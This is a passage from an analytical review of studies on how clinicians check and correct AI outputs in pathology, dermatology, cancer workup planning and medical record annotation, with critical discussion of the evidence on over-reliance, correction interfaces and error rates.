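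Lindvall notes that such models can fail unexpectedly, for example because of a change in dye manufacturer or tissue thickness, or dust on the scanner glass. He also wants barriers against problems that nobody has thought of yet. The option of a full examination is one, but it works best when something on the slide looks wrong. The team also expects the system to improve by learning from the pathologist's verdicts. Verdicts on marked areas would mostly teach it about false alarms, and it can learn about a missed tumour only if someone finds the tumour by other means.

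### Building a tumour grade from several criteria

To grade a meningioma, a type of brain tumour, a pathologist has to search for several features at once. The grade affects treatment, since surgery or radiation alone can be enough for grade 1, while grades 2 and 3 often need both. *xPath* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the World Health Organization's grading rules. A tumour is grade 2 if it has 4 to 19 dividing cells in ten consecutive high-power fields (areas visible at 400-fold magnification), if it invades the brain, or if it has at least three of five other features, such as dead tissue or unusually crowded cells. It is grade 3 if it has 20 or more dividing cells in those ten fields. Certain rare subtypes also raise the grade.

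The software, also called xPath, applies these rules to the output of several models. Its interface has four levels:

1. A suggested grade, with an arrow pointing to the criterion that decided it.
2. A list of eight criteria with the software's finding for each, which the pathologist can override.
3. Sample images behind each finding, which she can approve, decline or mark as uncertain.
4. The place on the slide that each sample comes from, so she can zoom in and look at the surrounding tissue.

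Her corrections update the suggested grade. Suppose the software counts six dividing cells and finds nothing else of note, so the suggested grade is 2. If she declines three of the six, the count falls to three and the suggested grade falls to 1. If the count had been twelve, the same three corrections would have left the grade unchanged. Participants in the evaluation stopped when the corrected count was far from a cut-off and searched further when it was close. One of them started from 19 dividing cells, found five more and settled on grade 3.

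Gu, Liang and colleagues, in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2022), compared the tool with an ordinary slide viewer without AI. They tested 12 medical professionals from three American centres, eight of them residents (doctors still training in pathology). Participants graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with xPath and 7 of 12 with the viewer. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the two tools were equally good, a simple test that treats every grading as independent gives about a 12% chance of a gap this large. Each participant graded one case with the viewer and between one and four with xPath, depending on speed, so quicker participants counted for more in xPath's total.

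In all three errors with xPath, the grade was too low, and Gu and colleagues attribute each error to over-reliance on the AI. The participants spent most of their effort on the evidence the software presented and missed features it had failed to detect. One said, "I would forget that I should look at the entire case myself." The extra levels made it easy to check what the models had found but drew attention away from the rest of the slide.

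Participants also took 1 minute 17 seconds longer per case with xPath than with the viewer (7 minutes 13 seconds with xPath). They kept their usual routine and checked the software's evidence as well. Even so, they reported that xPath took less effort and reduced their workload. (The mean effort score for xPath, 0.91 on a scale that starts at 1, can't be right, but the workload ratings support the same conclusion.) Clinicians' impressions of how much work a tool saves are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how long they take.

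The result might differ in a real laboratory. A full case has more than ten slides and takes a resident about an hour, whereas the test cases were small pieces that an expert had chosen because they contained the decisive tissue. With more tissue to search, xPath might save time, but the models would also have more chances to miss something.

Participants showed some signs of choosing levels sensibly. For example, most checked for brain invasion themselves because this was faster than going through the software's suggestions. They used the model's confidence less. They rated the displays of probability and confidence 3.8 and 3.9 out of 7 for helpfulness, partly because the displays were hard to read, and rated the list of criteria 6.5.

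### Guiding the search for dividing cells

NaviPath is designed for one part of this work, finding dividing cells. Pathologists usually survey a slide at low magnification, pick out promising areas and then zoom in. To match these steps, NaviPath marks places at three sizes: areas about 2.5 millimetres wide, high-power fields of about 0.4 millimetres within them, and boxes around single suspected cells. The pathologist decides whether each suspected cell is really dividing. She can ignore any recommendation, but she can't add areas for the software to analyse, so she has to search unmarked tissue by hand.

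Sliders let her change what the software recommends. Three set how much weight it gives to the density of cells, the estimated chance that an area contains dividing cells, and the number of dividing cells detected. A fourth sets the sensitivity. In technical tests at the standard threshold, the model found 65% of dividing cells, and 70% of the cells it marked were dividing. A lower threshold raised the share found to 85%, but only 22% of the marked cells were dividing. On a slide with 100 dividing cells, the model would find 65 and give about 27 false alarms at the standard threshold, and would find 85 and give about 310 false alarms at the lower one.

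Participants usually set the sensitivity high, since they preferred dismissing false alarms to missing real cells. They chose the weights for the other three criteria at the start and left them alone, partly because moving a slider sometimes had no visible effect. One participant asked for preset values because adjusting the sliders over hundreds of slides would be a lot of work. These findings matter for designs that expect clinicians to adjust the level of checking throughout a case.

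The evaluation had 15 participants, 13 of them residents, from five medical centres in two countries. Each read one scan by hand and a different one with NaviPath. The scans showed mammary tumours from dogs because a public data set of these tumours was available with every dividing cell marked. The table gives the precision and recall for the dividing cells reported in each condition.

| Condition | Mean precision | Mean recall |
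|---|---|---|
| Pathologist without AI | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Pathologist with NaviPath | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| AI alone | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The improvements over manual work were large and statistically significant, but those over AI alone were not significant. The figures for AI alone cover only the areas participants visited while using NaviPath, so they don't show how many dividing cells the model missed elsewhere on the slide.

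Readings took longer on average with NaviPath (13 minutes 8 seconds) than by hand (10 minutes 27 seconds), although this difference could be due to chance. Gu and colleagues report that participants saw more than twice as many dividing cells per second with the tool. This measure counts every dividing cell in the areas on the screen, whether or not the participant recognised it. It shows that NaviPath took people to the right places, but it doesn't measure time saved.

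NaviPath also made searches more alike. On one scan, the paths of three participants working by hand barely overlapped, and all three skipped a piece of tissue with a cluster of dividing cells. Three others who used it followed similar paths, and two of them examined that piece. This helps when the model marks the right areas, but when it misses one, pathologists who follow its marks will tend to miss it too.

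### Separating the interface from the AI

The trials of xPath and NaviPath compared working with both a model and a layered interface to working with neither. A pathologist might have done just as well with a plain list of the model's findings, but neither trial tested this. To measure what the interface adds, a study has to keep the model the same and vary the interface.

Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, made such a comparison with SMILY, a search engine for tissue images. A pathologist who is unsure about a sample can use it to find similar images from earlier patients, along with their diagnoses. The trouble is that two images can be similar in many ways, and the algorithm may match an irrelevant feature. SMILY has three tools to correct this:

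- She can crop the image to the part that matters, such as a single gland.
- She can pick useful results and ask for more like them.
- She can move a slider to get more or less of a medical concept, such as fused glands.

The sliders work because a neural network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, which serve as coordinates, and places similar images close together. Pathologists label some images that show fused glands, and a simple classifier finds the direction **v** that leads from images without the feature towards images with it. If the original image is at **q** and the slider is at *a*, the software searches around the point

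**q**′ = **q** + *a***v**.

About 20 labelled examples gave nearly the same direction as the full set of labels. Pathologists rated how strongly the results showed the desired concept, without knowing which had been adjusted. The average rating rose from 2.6 to 5.4 out of 7 with adjustment.

Twelve pathologists then assessed six difficult prostate images each, three with SMILY and three with a conventional list of similar images. They rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and reported slightly less effort. They trusted SMILY more, rating its capability at 6.0 against 4.7 for the conventional list. Cai and colleagues found no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, but they say that detecting a subtle difference would take a full clinical trial.

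So the controls increased trust without a measured gain in accuracy. This could be harmful if clinicians came to trust unreliable results. But the pathologists also used the controls to test how the algorithm behaved and to tell its errors from their own, which could help them decide when to trust it. SMILY supplies images for comparison and doesn't propose a diagnosis, so the result may not apply to a tool like xPath.

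These tools are all research prototypes. Participants used xPath, NaviPath and SMILY for less than three hours each, far less time than pathologists who review AI scores in routine PD-L1 work have spent with those scores.

### Combining several pathologists' judgements

Another way to catch errors is to combine several people's answers. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority voting of doctors improves appropriateness of AI reliance in pathology*, had 32 pathology professionals from ten American centres look for dividing cells in 48 small images of meningiomas, first by hand and then, after a break of at least three months, with AI help. The researchers then drew random groups from the 29 who had used the AI and kept only the cells that more than half of a group had reported. The group members never discussed the images.

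Two ratios measure whether people relied on the AI appropriately:

- Relative AI reliance covers judgements where the person was wrong alone and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers judgements where the person was right alone and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

If a pathologist working without AI makes 20 errors on cases the AI gets right, and corrects 15 of them when she sees its output, her relative AI reliance is 0.75. For a group, the same ratios are based on its majority vote with and without AI. Groups of three scored 0.85 on AI reliance, compared with 0.78 for individuals, and 0.96 on self-reliance, compared with 0.74 for individuals. Both differences were statistically significant.

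The effect on the final results was smaller:

| Condition | Mean precision | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|
| One participant with AI | 0.824 | 0.817 |
| Three with AI, by vote | 0.902 | 0.843 |
| Five with AI, by vote | 0.924 | 0.850 |
| Nine with AI, by vote | 0.934 | 0.850 |
| AI alone | 0.961 | 0.841 |

Precision was significantly higher than a single participant's only with five voters, and recall didn't differ significantly between group sizes. The AI alone had higher precision than any of the groups. Voting therefore helped people use the AI better, but on these images letting the AI work alone would have been about as accurate. The model might do worse at a hospital with different scanners or stains, which could change this comparison.

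Voting works best when people make different mistakes. If three readers each get 20% of judgements wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, voting corrects none of them. A shared AI pushes readers towards the same mistakes, and in this study its false detections increased the number of participants who reported the same wrong cell. Most of these cells still did not get a majority, so the vote removed them.

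Participants could open an explanation for each cell the AI marked, but 14 of the 29 never did, and the rest spent about four seconds on each one they opened. This favours voting over more interface levels, because an extra level doesn't help people who don't use it, while voting adds no steps for the individual pathologist. Another eight participants kept the AI's marks hidden most of the time and switched them on briefly for each image. Gu and colleagues compare this to techniques that make people think for themselves before they see a machine's advice.

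Participants may have learned something about the test from the first round, because afterwards they received reports showing which answers they had got wrong. The researchers withdrew the reports after two weeks and rotated or flipped the images for the second round. Any remaining learning would have affected single readers and groups alike, so it matters less for the comparison between them.

The main drawback is the staff time required. One participant needed about 23 minutes for the 48 images with AI, so a group of three would need about 69 minutes, plus time for coordination. Gu and colleagues suggest using three experts when both the AI and the humans are confident and larger groups for harder cases, but they didn't test this tiered design.

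The study also left out the hardest part of a search, which is deciding where on a slide to look. A specialist had already picked out the 48 images that participants used, each only 0.4 millimetres wide. If three pathologists all examined only the areas that a model had marked, they would all miss a tumour elsewhere on the slide and agree that the sample was cancer-free.

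## Correcting intermediate findings: skin lesions and cancer guidelines

xPath worked out a tumour grade from a list of criteria, so a pathologist could override one criterion and get a new grade. Any system that first states intermediate findings and then derives its conclusion from them allows this kind of correction, with levels connected as in the verification staircase.

In xPath, the step from criteria to grade followed published rules, but a model can also learn this step from examples. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models with two parts. The first part, *g*, turns an image *x* into scores for a list of named findings, **ĉ** = *g*(*x*). The second part, *f*, turns these scores into a prediction, *ŷ* = *f*(**ĉ**). The list is a bottleneck because *f* receives nothing else. In what the paper calls an intervention, a clinician who thinks one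 finding is wrong corrects its score, and the model computes *f* again. An ordinary neural network predicts directly from the image, so it has no named findings for a clinician to correct.

### From finding to correction to new prediction

Dermatologists can use a seven-point checklist to judge from a magnified image whether a skin lesion may be melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer. According to *Integrating Clinical Knowledge Graphs and Gradient-Based Neural Systems for Enhanced Melanoma Diagnosis* (2024), the checklist gives two points for each of three major signs: an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and irregular blood vessels. It gives one point for each of four minor signs, including irregular streaks and dots.

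Suppose a model looks for these signs and the software flags every lesion with at least three points. An invented case might go like this:

1. The model reports an atypical pigment network and irregular streaks. The score is 3, so the software flags the lesion.
2. The dermatologist agrees about the network, but sees that the "streaks" are hairs lying across the skin.
3. She changes the streaks to "absent". The score drops to 2 and the flag disappears.

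A concept bottleneck model does much the same with weights learned from data. *SkinCon* (2023) presents a set of skin images that dermatologists labelled with clinical findings. In a model built on these labels, ulcers, visible small blood vessels and black colour pointed towards cancer, while scars pointed towards a harmless lesion. But skin cancers that return after surgery appear near the old scar. A dermatologist who correctly adds a scar that the model missed could therefore make the prediction worse for a patient whose cancer has returned.

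### Simulated corrections

Much of the evidence that corrections help comes from simulations in which the corrector never makes a mistake. Koh and colleagues trained models to predict ten findings, such as bone spurs, from knee X-rays and then grade arthritis from those findings. They then replaced some predicted findings with the values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two findings reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. They add that only careful human studies could show whether a radiologist and the model together would do better than either alone.

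For skin lesions, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024), in *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*, write the predicted findings as text and give them to a language model, which chooses between melanoma and a harmless mole. A clinician can correct a finding by editing the text. The researchers simulated this on three data sets by replacing the predicted findings with the true ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose by 10.9 to 20.6 percentage points with one language model but only by 4.5 to 6.2 with another. On one data set, the first reached 80% and the second 58% with the true findings, so correcting findings can't make up for a language model that uses them poorly. Part of the gain may come from a change of vocabulary, because the predicted and true findings came from different lists.

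Experts who correct a model's findings make mistakes too. *Bulk Production Augmentation Towards Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis* (2021) cites a study in which 40 experts using the seven-point checklist missed a quarter of the melanomas (sensitivity 75.0%, specificity 76.2%). In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), correcting 18 findings raised a model's accuracy by 8.8 points to 82.8%, but deliberately wrong corrections lowered its performance.

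### When dermatologists make the corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulated corrector with people. They trained a concept bottleneck model on the SkinCon images to predict from 22 findings whether a lesion is malignant. On its test images, the model got 91.2% of the findings and 88.5% of the malignancy predictions right. It correctly classified seven of the ten images used in the experiment.

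Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology decided whether each of these images showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the prediction and the findings, and could change each finding with a slider that updated the prediction. Half of them also saw heatmaps of the image areas each finding was based on. Because all twelve could correct the findings, the only possible comparison is between those who did and those who didn't.

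Seven of the twelve participants made 93 changes in total. Furby and colleagues classify 48 of these as corrections of errors and 45 as adjustments, such as those made to explore how the model reacts. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the prediction.

Doctors agreed with the model's initial prediction in 81.8% of the 88 readings where they made no changes and 65.6% of the 32 readings where they made changes. Furby and colleagues suggest that people who made no changes trusted the model too much, since it was right only 70% of the time, and that making changes brought trust closer to the model's accuracy. But the doctors may have used the sliders when they already disagreed. A person could also match the model's error rate by disagreeing with it on a random 30% of images, without knowing which predictions were wrong.

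After the changes, agreement with the model's final prediction was still 65.6%. Furby and colleagues also report 78.1% agreement if a match with any prediction the model showed during the reading counts. Because there are only two possible diagnoses, this measure counts every reading in which the prediction flipped as a match.

Together with the model, doctors who made changes got 55 of 70 answers right (78.6%), and those who made none got 39 of 50 right (78.0%). This difference could easily be chance. The changes generally made the list of findings more accurate, but the model's own predictions mostly didn't improve. Furby and colleagues think the model gives weight to different findings than the doctors do.

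Their second experiment did include groups that could not correct the findings. Its 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. The findings were facts about the cards, such as the player's total, and the correct answer was the best move. One version of the model was right 98.9% of the time in tests and the other 81.3%. The table gives the players' accuracy.

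| What players had | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Prediction and fixed findings | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Changeable findings, no changes made | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changeable findings, changes made | 83.8% | 84.3% |

(The last two rows leave out the groups that also saw heatmaps.) Seeing the findings improved accuracy significantly, but changing them did not, although the results for the less accurate model point toward an improvement. When players changed a finding, their agreement with the model's prediction still rose, from 76.7% before the change to 83.3% after it. Corrections can therefore increase people's agreement with the model without making them more accurate.

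With about 13 people in each group, this experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 705 lay participants judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The model used six findings and was right on eight of each participant's ten items.

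| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and fixed findings | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and changeable findings | 83% | 83% |

Changeable findings were no better than fixed ones in either task. However, about a third of the people who could change findings never did. Excluding them raised accuracy in the bird task to 86%, significantly above that of the group that saw only the prediction. People who chose to use the controls may already have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because excluding such participants made no difference in the email task. They suggest that correction helps most when the task feels hard and the findings are easy to recognise. Correction may therefore help dermatologists less if they are confident in their own diagnosis and the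 findings are partly a matter of judgement.

### Applying cancer guidelines to patient records

Before cancer treatment, a patient usually needs a workup, which is a set of tests and scans. Guidelines specify which ones, depending on facts that may be scattered over many pages of the patient's records. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela et al., 2025) describes a system from the company Color Health that handles this in two steps.

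Beforehand, a language model translates the guidelines into questions, called decision factors, and logical rules that connect the answers to recommendations. Experts review the rules. For each patient, a language model then answers every question with "yes", "no" or "unknown", gives its reasoning and cites sentences from the record. In step 1, a clinician reviews and corrects these answers. The software then applies the rules to the answers and produces a list of workup items, each marked as complete or missing. In step 2, the clinician reviews this list and can add, edit or remove items directly.

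In one case, the system answered "no" to whether a patient was younger than 65, although the patient was 56. Its guidelines offer a broad genetic test to breast cancer patients under 65, so this one wrong answer could have removed the test from the list. Changing the answer to "yes" would restore the test.

Color Health ran the study with the University of California, San Francisco, which supplied the records of 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer. The system processed each patient's records twice, once using those up to diagnosis and once using those up to the start of treatment. One primary care physician, employed by Color Health, reviewed all the output.

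| | Decision factors (step 1) | Workup items (step 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,532 | 2,971 |
| Changed by the physician | 260 (2.1%) | 135 (4.5%) |
| Valid corrections | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Physician's mistakes | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Artefacts of the study data | 0.7% | none reported |

Of the valid corrections in step 1, 40% fixed wrong inferences, such as concluding that a patient was past menopause because she was over 50. Another 37% concerned dates and ages, and 23% came from ambiguous questions. In step 2, 47% concerned dates, 39% came from physicians whose clinical judgement differed from the guidelines, and 14% fixed wrong inferences.

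Al-Dajani and colleagues don't report how often a corrected factor changed the list of tests, so these figures show little about the effect on the final recommendations. Some of the changes in step 2 left the list as it was. In one, the physician corrected a patient's age from 62 to 55 in the explanation for a genetic test, which the patient needed at either age. The step 1 answer on whether the patient was under 65 would have been right even if the reasoning behind it was wrong, so a count of changed answers can miss such errors.

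### What correction rates can and cannot show

Al-Dajani and colleagues conclude from the low number of changes that the system has "a high degree of clinical-level accuracy (>95%)". They had no independent standard, such as answers from specialists who read the records without seeing the system's output, so an error counted only if the physician noticed it.

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The rate of valid corrections is then *r* = *d* × *e*, so the true error rate is *e* = *r*/*d*. The study measured *r* but not *d*:

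| Share of errors caught | True error rate, factors | True error rate, workup items |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| 33% | 3.9% | 12.7% |

For the workup items, accuracy falls below 95% if the physician misses more than about one error in six. Lay participants in the experiments by Bogani and colleagues changed only 33% of the wrong findings about birds and 22% of those about emails. But these figures include people who never changed anything, and a physician would probably do better.

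The review times suggest that the checking was light. Step 1 took a median of 5.2 minutes for a breast cancer case with about 89 factors, or roughly 3.5 seconds per factor, and 2.3 minutes for a colon cancer case with 36 factors, or just under four seconds per factor. That may be enough time to notice an obviously wrong answer, but not to open the cited passages for most factors, and certainly not to check whether a factor marked "unknown" is documented elsewhere in the record.

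The choice of reviewer could also have affected which errors were found. Al-Dajani and colleagues built the system because primary care physicians have difficulty keeping up with cancer workups, but a primary care physician decided which of its outputs were wrong. This physician worked for the company whose product was being tested and saw the system's answer before forming a judgement, which leaves room for automation bias. The system may still have made few errors, and the physician may have caught nearly all of them.

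Even if the percentages are taken at face value, they don't show how many changes each patient's case had. The 260 changes over 200 runs average 1.3 per run, so a case with no changes may not have been typical. The two runs also used the same patients, and the later records included the earlier ones, so the 12,532 factors are not all independent tests.

A high correction rate would also be hard to interpret. A third of the changes in step 1 were made because names and dates were missing from the study data, and many in step 2 were made because a physician departed from guidelines that the system had followed correctly. Nearly half the changes made by Furby's dermatologists weren't clear error corrections.

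The simplest way to measure *d* would be to plant known errors in the output and count how many the physician finds. If the physician caught 45 of 50 planted errors, a correction rate of 4.2% would imply a true error rate of about 4.7%, provided the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones.

### When the needed finding is not on the list

Suppose a patient mentions that a mole has doubled in size in two months. The seven-point checklist has no entry for growth, so the dermatologist can correct every finding and still get a score of 2. She can then only overrule the whole prediction, as with an accept-or-reject tool, or raise the score by marking a sign she doesn't see. Marking that sign would produce the right warning but leave a false finding in the record.

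Developers can leave out findings for practical reasons. SkinCon has labels for 48 findings, but Furby and colleagues kept only the 22 that occurred in at least 50 images. A model can't easily learn a finding from a handful of examples, so the omitted findings tend to be rare.

The cancer system partly remedies this by letting the clinician edit its conclusions as well as its findings. In one case, it recommended a PET-CT scan because kidney failure and an enlarged heart suggested that the cancer had affected other organs. The physician judged that the cancer had caused neither and deleted the recommendation. If the list has no question about the cause, the physician can correct this error only by editing the conclusion.

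Another remedy is to let the model use information outside the list. Koh and colleagues discuss adding a direct connection from the image to the prediction, but warn that it may also carry information about the listed findings. If the dermatologist changes "streaks" to "absent", the direct connection may still respond to the streaks in the image. Extra information can also slip into the scores, which researchers call leakage. For example, a model might learn to give ulcers a score of 0.7 in one kind of lesion and 0.9 in another, and use the difference to tell the lesions apart. A correction that sets the score to 1 erases that difference. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that accurate human corrections can then make predictions worse.

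Correcting only some of the errors can do harm even without leakage. Suppose a melanoma has an atypical network and irregular dots, so its true score is 3. The model finds the network, misses the dots and wrongly reports streaks. It still arrives at a score of 3 and correctly flags the lesion. If the dermatologist removes the streaks but doesn't notice the dots, the score falls to 2 and the model no longer flags the lesion.

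Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how common such setbacks are in models that identify birds. Each model had 50 listed attributes and a side channel for other information. The researchers trained the models to do well once all 50 attributes were correct and then simulated corrections in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of these sequences, the average error at some point was higher than with no corrections. Further training that penalised such steps reduced the share to 51.4%. The increases were small on average, and the experiment used no medical data. But clinicians who correct only two or three findings will usually stop partway through such a sequence.

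Corrections did harm more often when the list was less complete. In similar experiments, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) found that corrections stopped helping some models when the list was incomplete, but could help them again when it was complete. Completeness is easier to achieve for a fixed set of bird species than for patients. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that there is still no general method for interpreting unlisted information and adding it safely in high-risk uses. Clinicians therefore need a way to change the conclusion directly when the right findings lead to the wrong one.

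## Annotating and coding medical records: confidence flags and batch labels

Color Health's system worked through a fixed list of questions about each patient's records, but hospitals and researchers often need standard labels for everything clinically relevant in a record. Doctors write much of a record as free text, in shorthand that differs between specialties and hospitals. Somebody has to translate that text into standard labels before anyone can bill for a treatment, count cases of a disease or find patients for a study.

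In annotation, a person marks each phrase that names a symptom, drug, procedure or other clinical concept and links it to an entry in a standard vocabulary. In diagnosis coding, a trained coder reads the record and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). One widely used version has about 69,000 codes. According to *Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases*, a discharge record may contain up to 20 codes, and coders in one trial averaged 20 minutes per patient.

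Both tasks suit tiered checking because they consist of many small decisions that vary widely in difficulty. "Hypertension" nearly always gets the same label, so a glance is enough. But "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), mental status or medical student, and the annotator has to read the surrounding text to know which. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that automatic systems got only about half of the concepts in a note fully right, mostly the common ones.

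Errors in billing codes also have unequal costs. *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* explains that a missed code loses the hospital revenue, while an unjustified one brings a penalty of three times what it earned and a risk of prosecution for fraud. If every unjustified code were penalized, adding a doubtful code would pay only when it was more than 75% likely to be right, even ignoring the risk of prosecution.

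### Suggested labels that users could search past

Levy and colleagues built an annotation platform and tested it with 18 people from nine American medical institutions. They call the participants clinicians, but 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students and only four had graduated. Each spent about eight hours on the task, in two stages.

In the first stage, participants highlighted a phrase and the software listed ten possible labels from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. They could pick one, search the vocabulary, or record that nothing matched. Five participants worked without the list. Six had a standard list, which contained a correct label 83% of the time. Seven had a weakened list, from which the researchers had removed the correct label for a quarter of the less obvious phrases. This list contained a correct label 73% of the time.

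Both lists halved the median time to label a phrase, from six seconds to three. Participants with the standard list also made more annotations, 375 on average compared with 337 for those without a list. The median participant with the standard list found and correctly labelled 80% of the concepts in the reference annotations, against 76% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The software recorded how often participants searched beyond the ten labels:

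| List | Correct label in both lists | Correct label in neither list | Correct label only in the standard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17% | 85% | 15% |
| Weakened | 17% | 82% | 73% |

Of the tools discussed so far, this one gives the clearest sign that users can stop when a prediction is good and go further when it is bad. The task made this fairly easy, though, because someone who knows that "carbo" is short for the drug carboplatin can see at once that carboplatin isn't on the list. A radiologist looking at a tumour volume has no known answer to compare it with.

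Participants did worse when the software failed on a phrase it would normally have handled. They searched for 73% of the phrases whose correct label the researchers had removed, significantly less often than for phrases that were hard for the software anyway. They found and correctly labelled 53% of these concepts, compared with 76% in the other two groups. Some recorded that no label existed, and others chose a close but incorrect one, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo" when a search would have found "echocardiogram". Levy and colleagues think these participants had learned which phrases the software should be able to label, and searched less when they expected a correct answer to be there.

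An update to the model could cause the same problem for users of the verification staircase, who might keep checking the kinds of slide that the old version got wrong.

### Prefilled annotations and confidence flags

In the second stage, the software marked phrases and chose their labels before the participant began. It did this wherever the text exactly matched an entry in the vocabulary, which covered 76% of the reference annotations. The participant could accept a suggestion with one click, change its label or delete it. She could also mark other phrases herself, with the standard list of ten labels to help. The researchers assigned participants to four new groups:

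| Group | Participants | Prefilled suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 3 | None |
| Standard | 4 | All phrases right, 85% of labels right |
| Flagged | 5 | As standard, with each label flagged as high or low confidence |
| Weakened | 5 | As standard, plus extra suggestions on wrong phrases |

These groups add up to 17, but Levy and colleagues write that the same 18 people took part and don't explain the difference. The missing participant matters most for the group without suggestions, which had only three people, or four if that person belonged there. They also give the number of extra wrong phrases as both 21 and 32, and elsewhere put the share of suggestions with a correct phrase and label at 81%.

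Participants accepted more than 99% of the suggestions that were completely right. When the phrase was right but the label was wrong, the median participant accepted 17% of the suggestions unchanged. Individual rates ranged from 8% to 58% and had no clear relation to skill. The person who accepted 58% had been more accurate than average for their group in the first stage. In one note about a persistent cough, ten people accepted the label "persistence", although they could have seen with one click that the vocabulary defines it as mental perseverance.

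On average, the weakened group kept a third of the suggestions on wrong phrases. One such phrase was "sister", which isn't a clinical concept, and another ran from the end of one sentence into the next. Nobody in the other groups marked any of the wrong phrases that Levy and colleagues give as examples.

The confidence flags made no noticeable difference to how often participants corrected wrong labels, and participants said they paid little attention to the flags. The flags also weren't very informative, which making them more visible would not fix. About a third of the labels had a low-confidence flag, and 70% of those were right, compared with 90% of the high-confidence ones. At those rates, a set of 300 labels would have 200 with high confidence, 20 of them wrong, and 100 with low confidence, 30 of them wrong. An annotator who checked only the low-confidence labels would review 70 correct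 ones and find at most 30 of the 50 errors.

### What the annotators stopped adding

The suggestions did the most harm on phrases that the software had left unmarked. The median participant marked 58% of these phrases in the groups given suggestions, compared with 74% in the group without suggestions. The gap was larger for compound terms such as "RV thrombus" (a clot in the right ventricle of the heart), at 31% compared with 64%.

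These figures are weak evidence by themselves because the comparison group was so small. Comparing each participant's two stages gives stronger evidence. On phrases the software wouldn't have prefilled, people who received suggestions did 12% worse on average in the second stage, and only one of them improved, while people without suggestions did 4% better.

The participants didn't notice that they were missing more of the phrases that had no prefilled annotation. In the exit survey, all of them said that the prefilled annotations made it easier to mark the remaining phrases. One wrote that they had made sure to double-check for unannotated parts, but the share of those phrases that this person marked had fallen from 63% to 37%. Users of xPath overlooked unmarked features in much the same way.

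Participants with suggestions still had slightly higher recall overall, because the software caught common terms that people working alone sometimes skip. This trade-off may be acceptable when the annotations are used directly. It is more worrying when they become training data for the next model, because people neglected the phrases that the current model can't find. The new model could learn that those phrases don't need a label.

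The gain in speed was also small. For a correct suggestion, participants took a median of five seconds to settle the label, compared with seven seconds for people without suggestions. For a wrong label, they were on average five seconds slower than people working from scratch. If *q* is the share of suggestions that are right, the average saving per suggestion in seconds is roughly

2*q* − 5(1 − *q*).

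The saving is positive only when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 81%, it is about 0.7 seconds. This calculation mixes medians and averages, so it is only a guide. But the participants described the suggestions as "much faster". Some accepted prefilled annotations in under a second each, and the very fast users tended to make more errors.

Levy and colleagues suggest several remedies but tested none of them. One person could annotate the note without suggestions, and a second could then add anything the software found that the first person missed. The software could mark phrases without choosing a label, so the annotator would have to think about each one. It could also plant wrong suggestions and alert people who accept them. The first remedy best protects the annotator's own search, but it gives up most of the time saved and needs a second person. In the study, mistakes had no consequences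 for patients, so the participants may have been less careful than they would be at work.

### Labelling many mentions at once

Annotation platforms can also save time by reusing labels for repeated terms. When a participant in Levy's experiment labelled "carbo" as carboplatin, the platform proposed the same label for every later "carbo" in that note. This saved her searching, but she still had to check each proposed label and accept, change or delete it.

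Batch labelling lets one action label a whole group of items, as with the clusters of tissue patches in the PD-L1 tool. IBM researchers studied it in 2021 with 156 crowd workers, who were not clinicians. Such results can show how an interface generally affects speed and attention, but not whether a medical coder would notice that two notes use "MS" in different senses.

The same group also studied suggestions for one item at a time. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021), 54 crowd workers sorted customers' questions about mobile phone service into 21 categories. Two groups first saw the five categories a model rated most likely, and could open the full list. The weaker model's first choice was right 44% of the time and the stronger model's 59%. People with either model were faster and about 6% more accurate than people without one,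 but the stronger model gave no significant advantage over the weaker.

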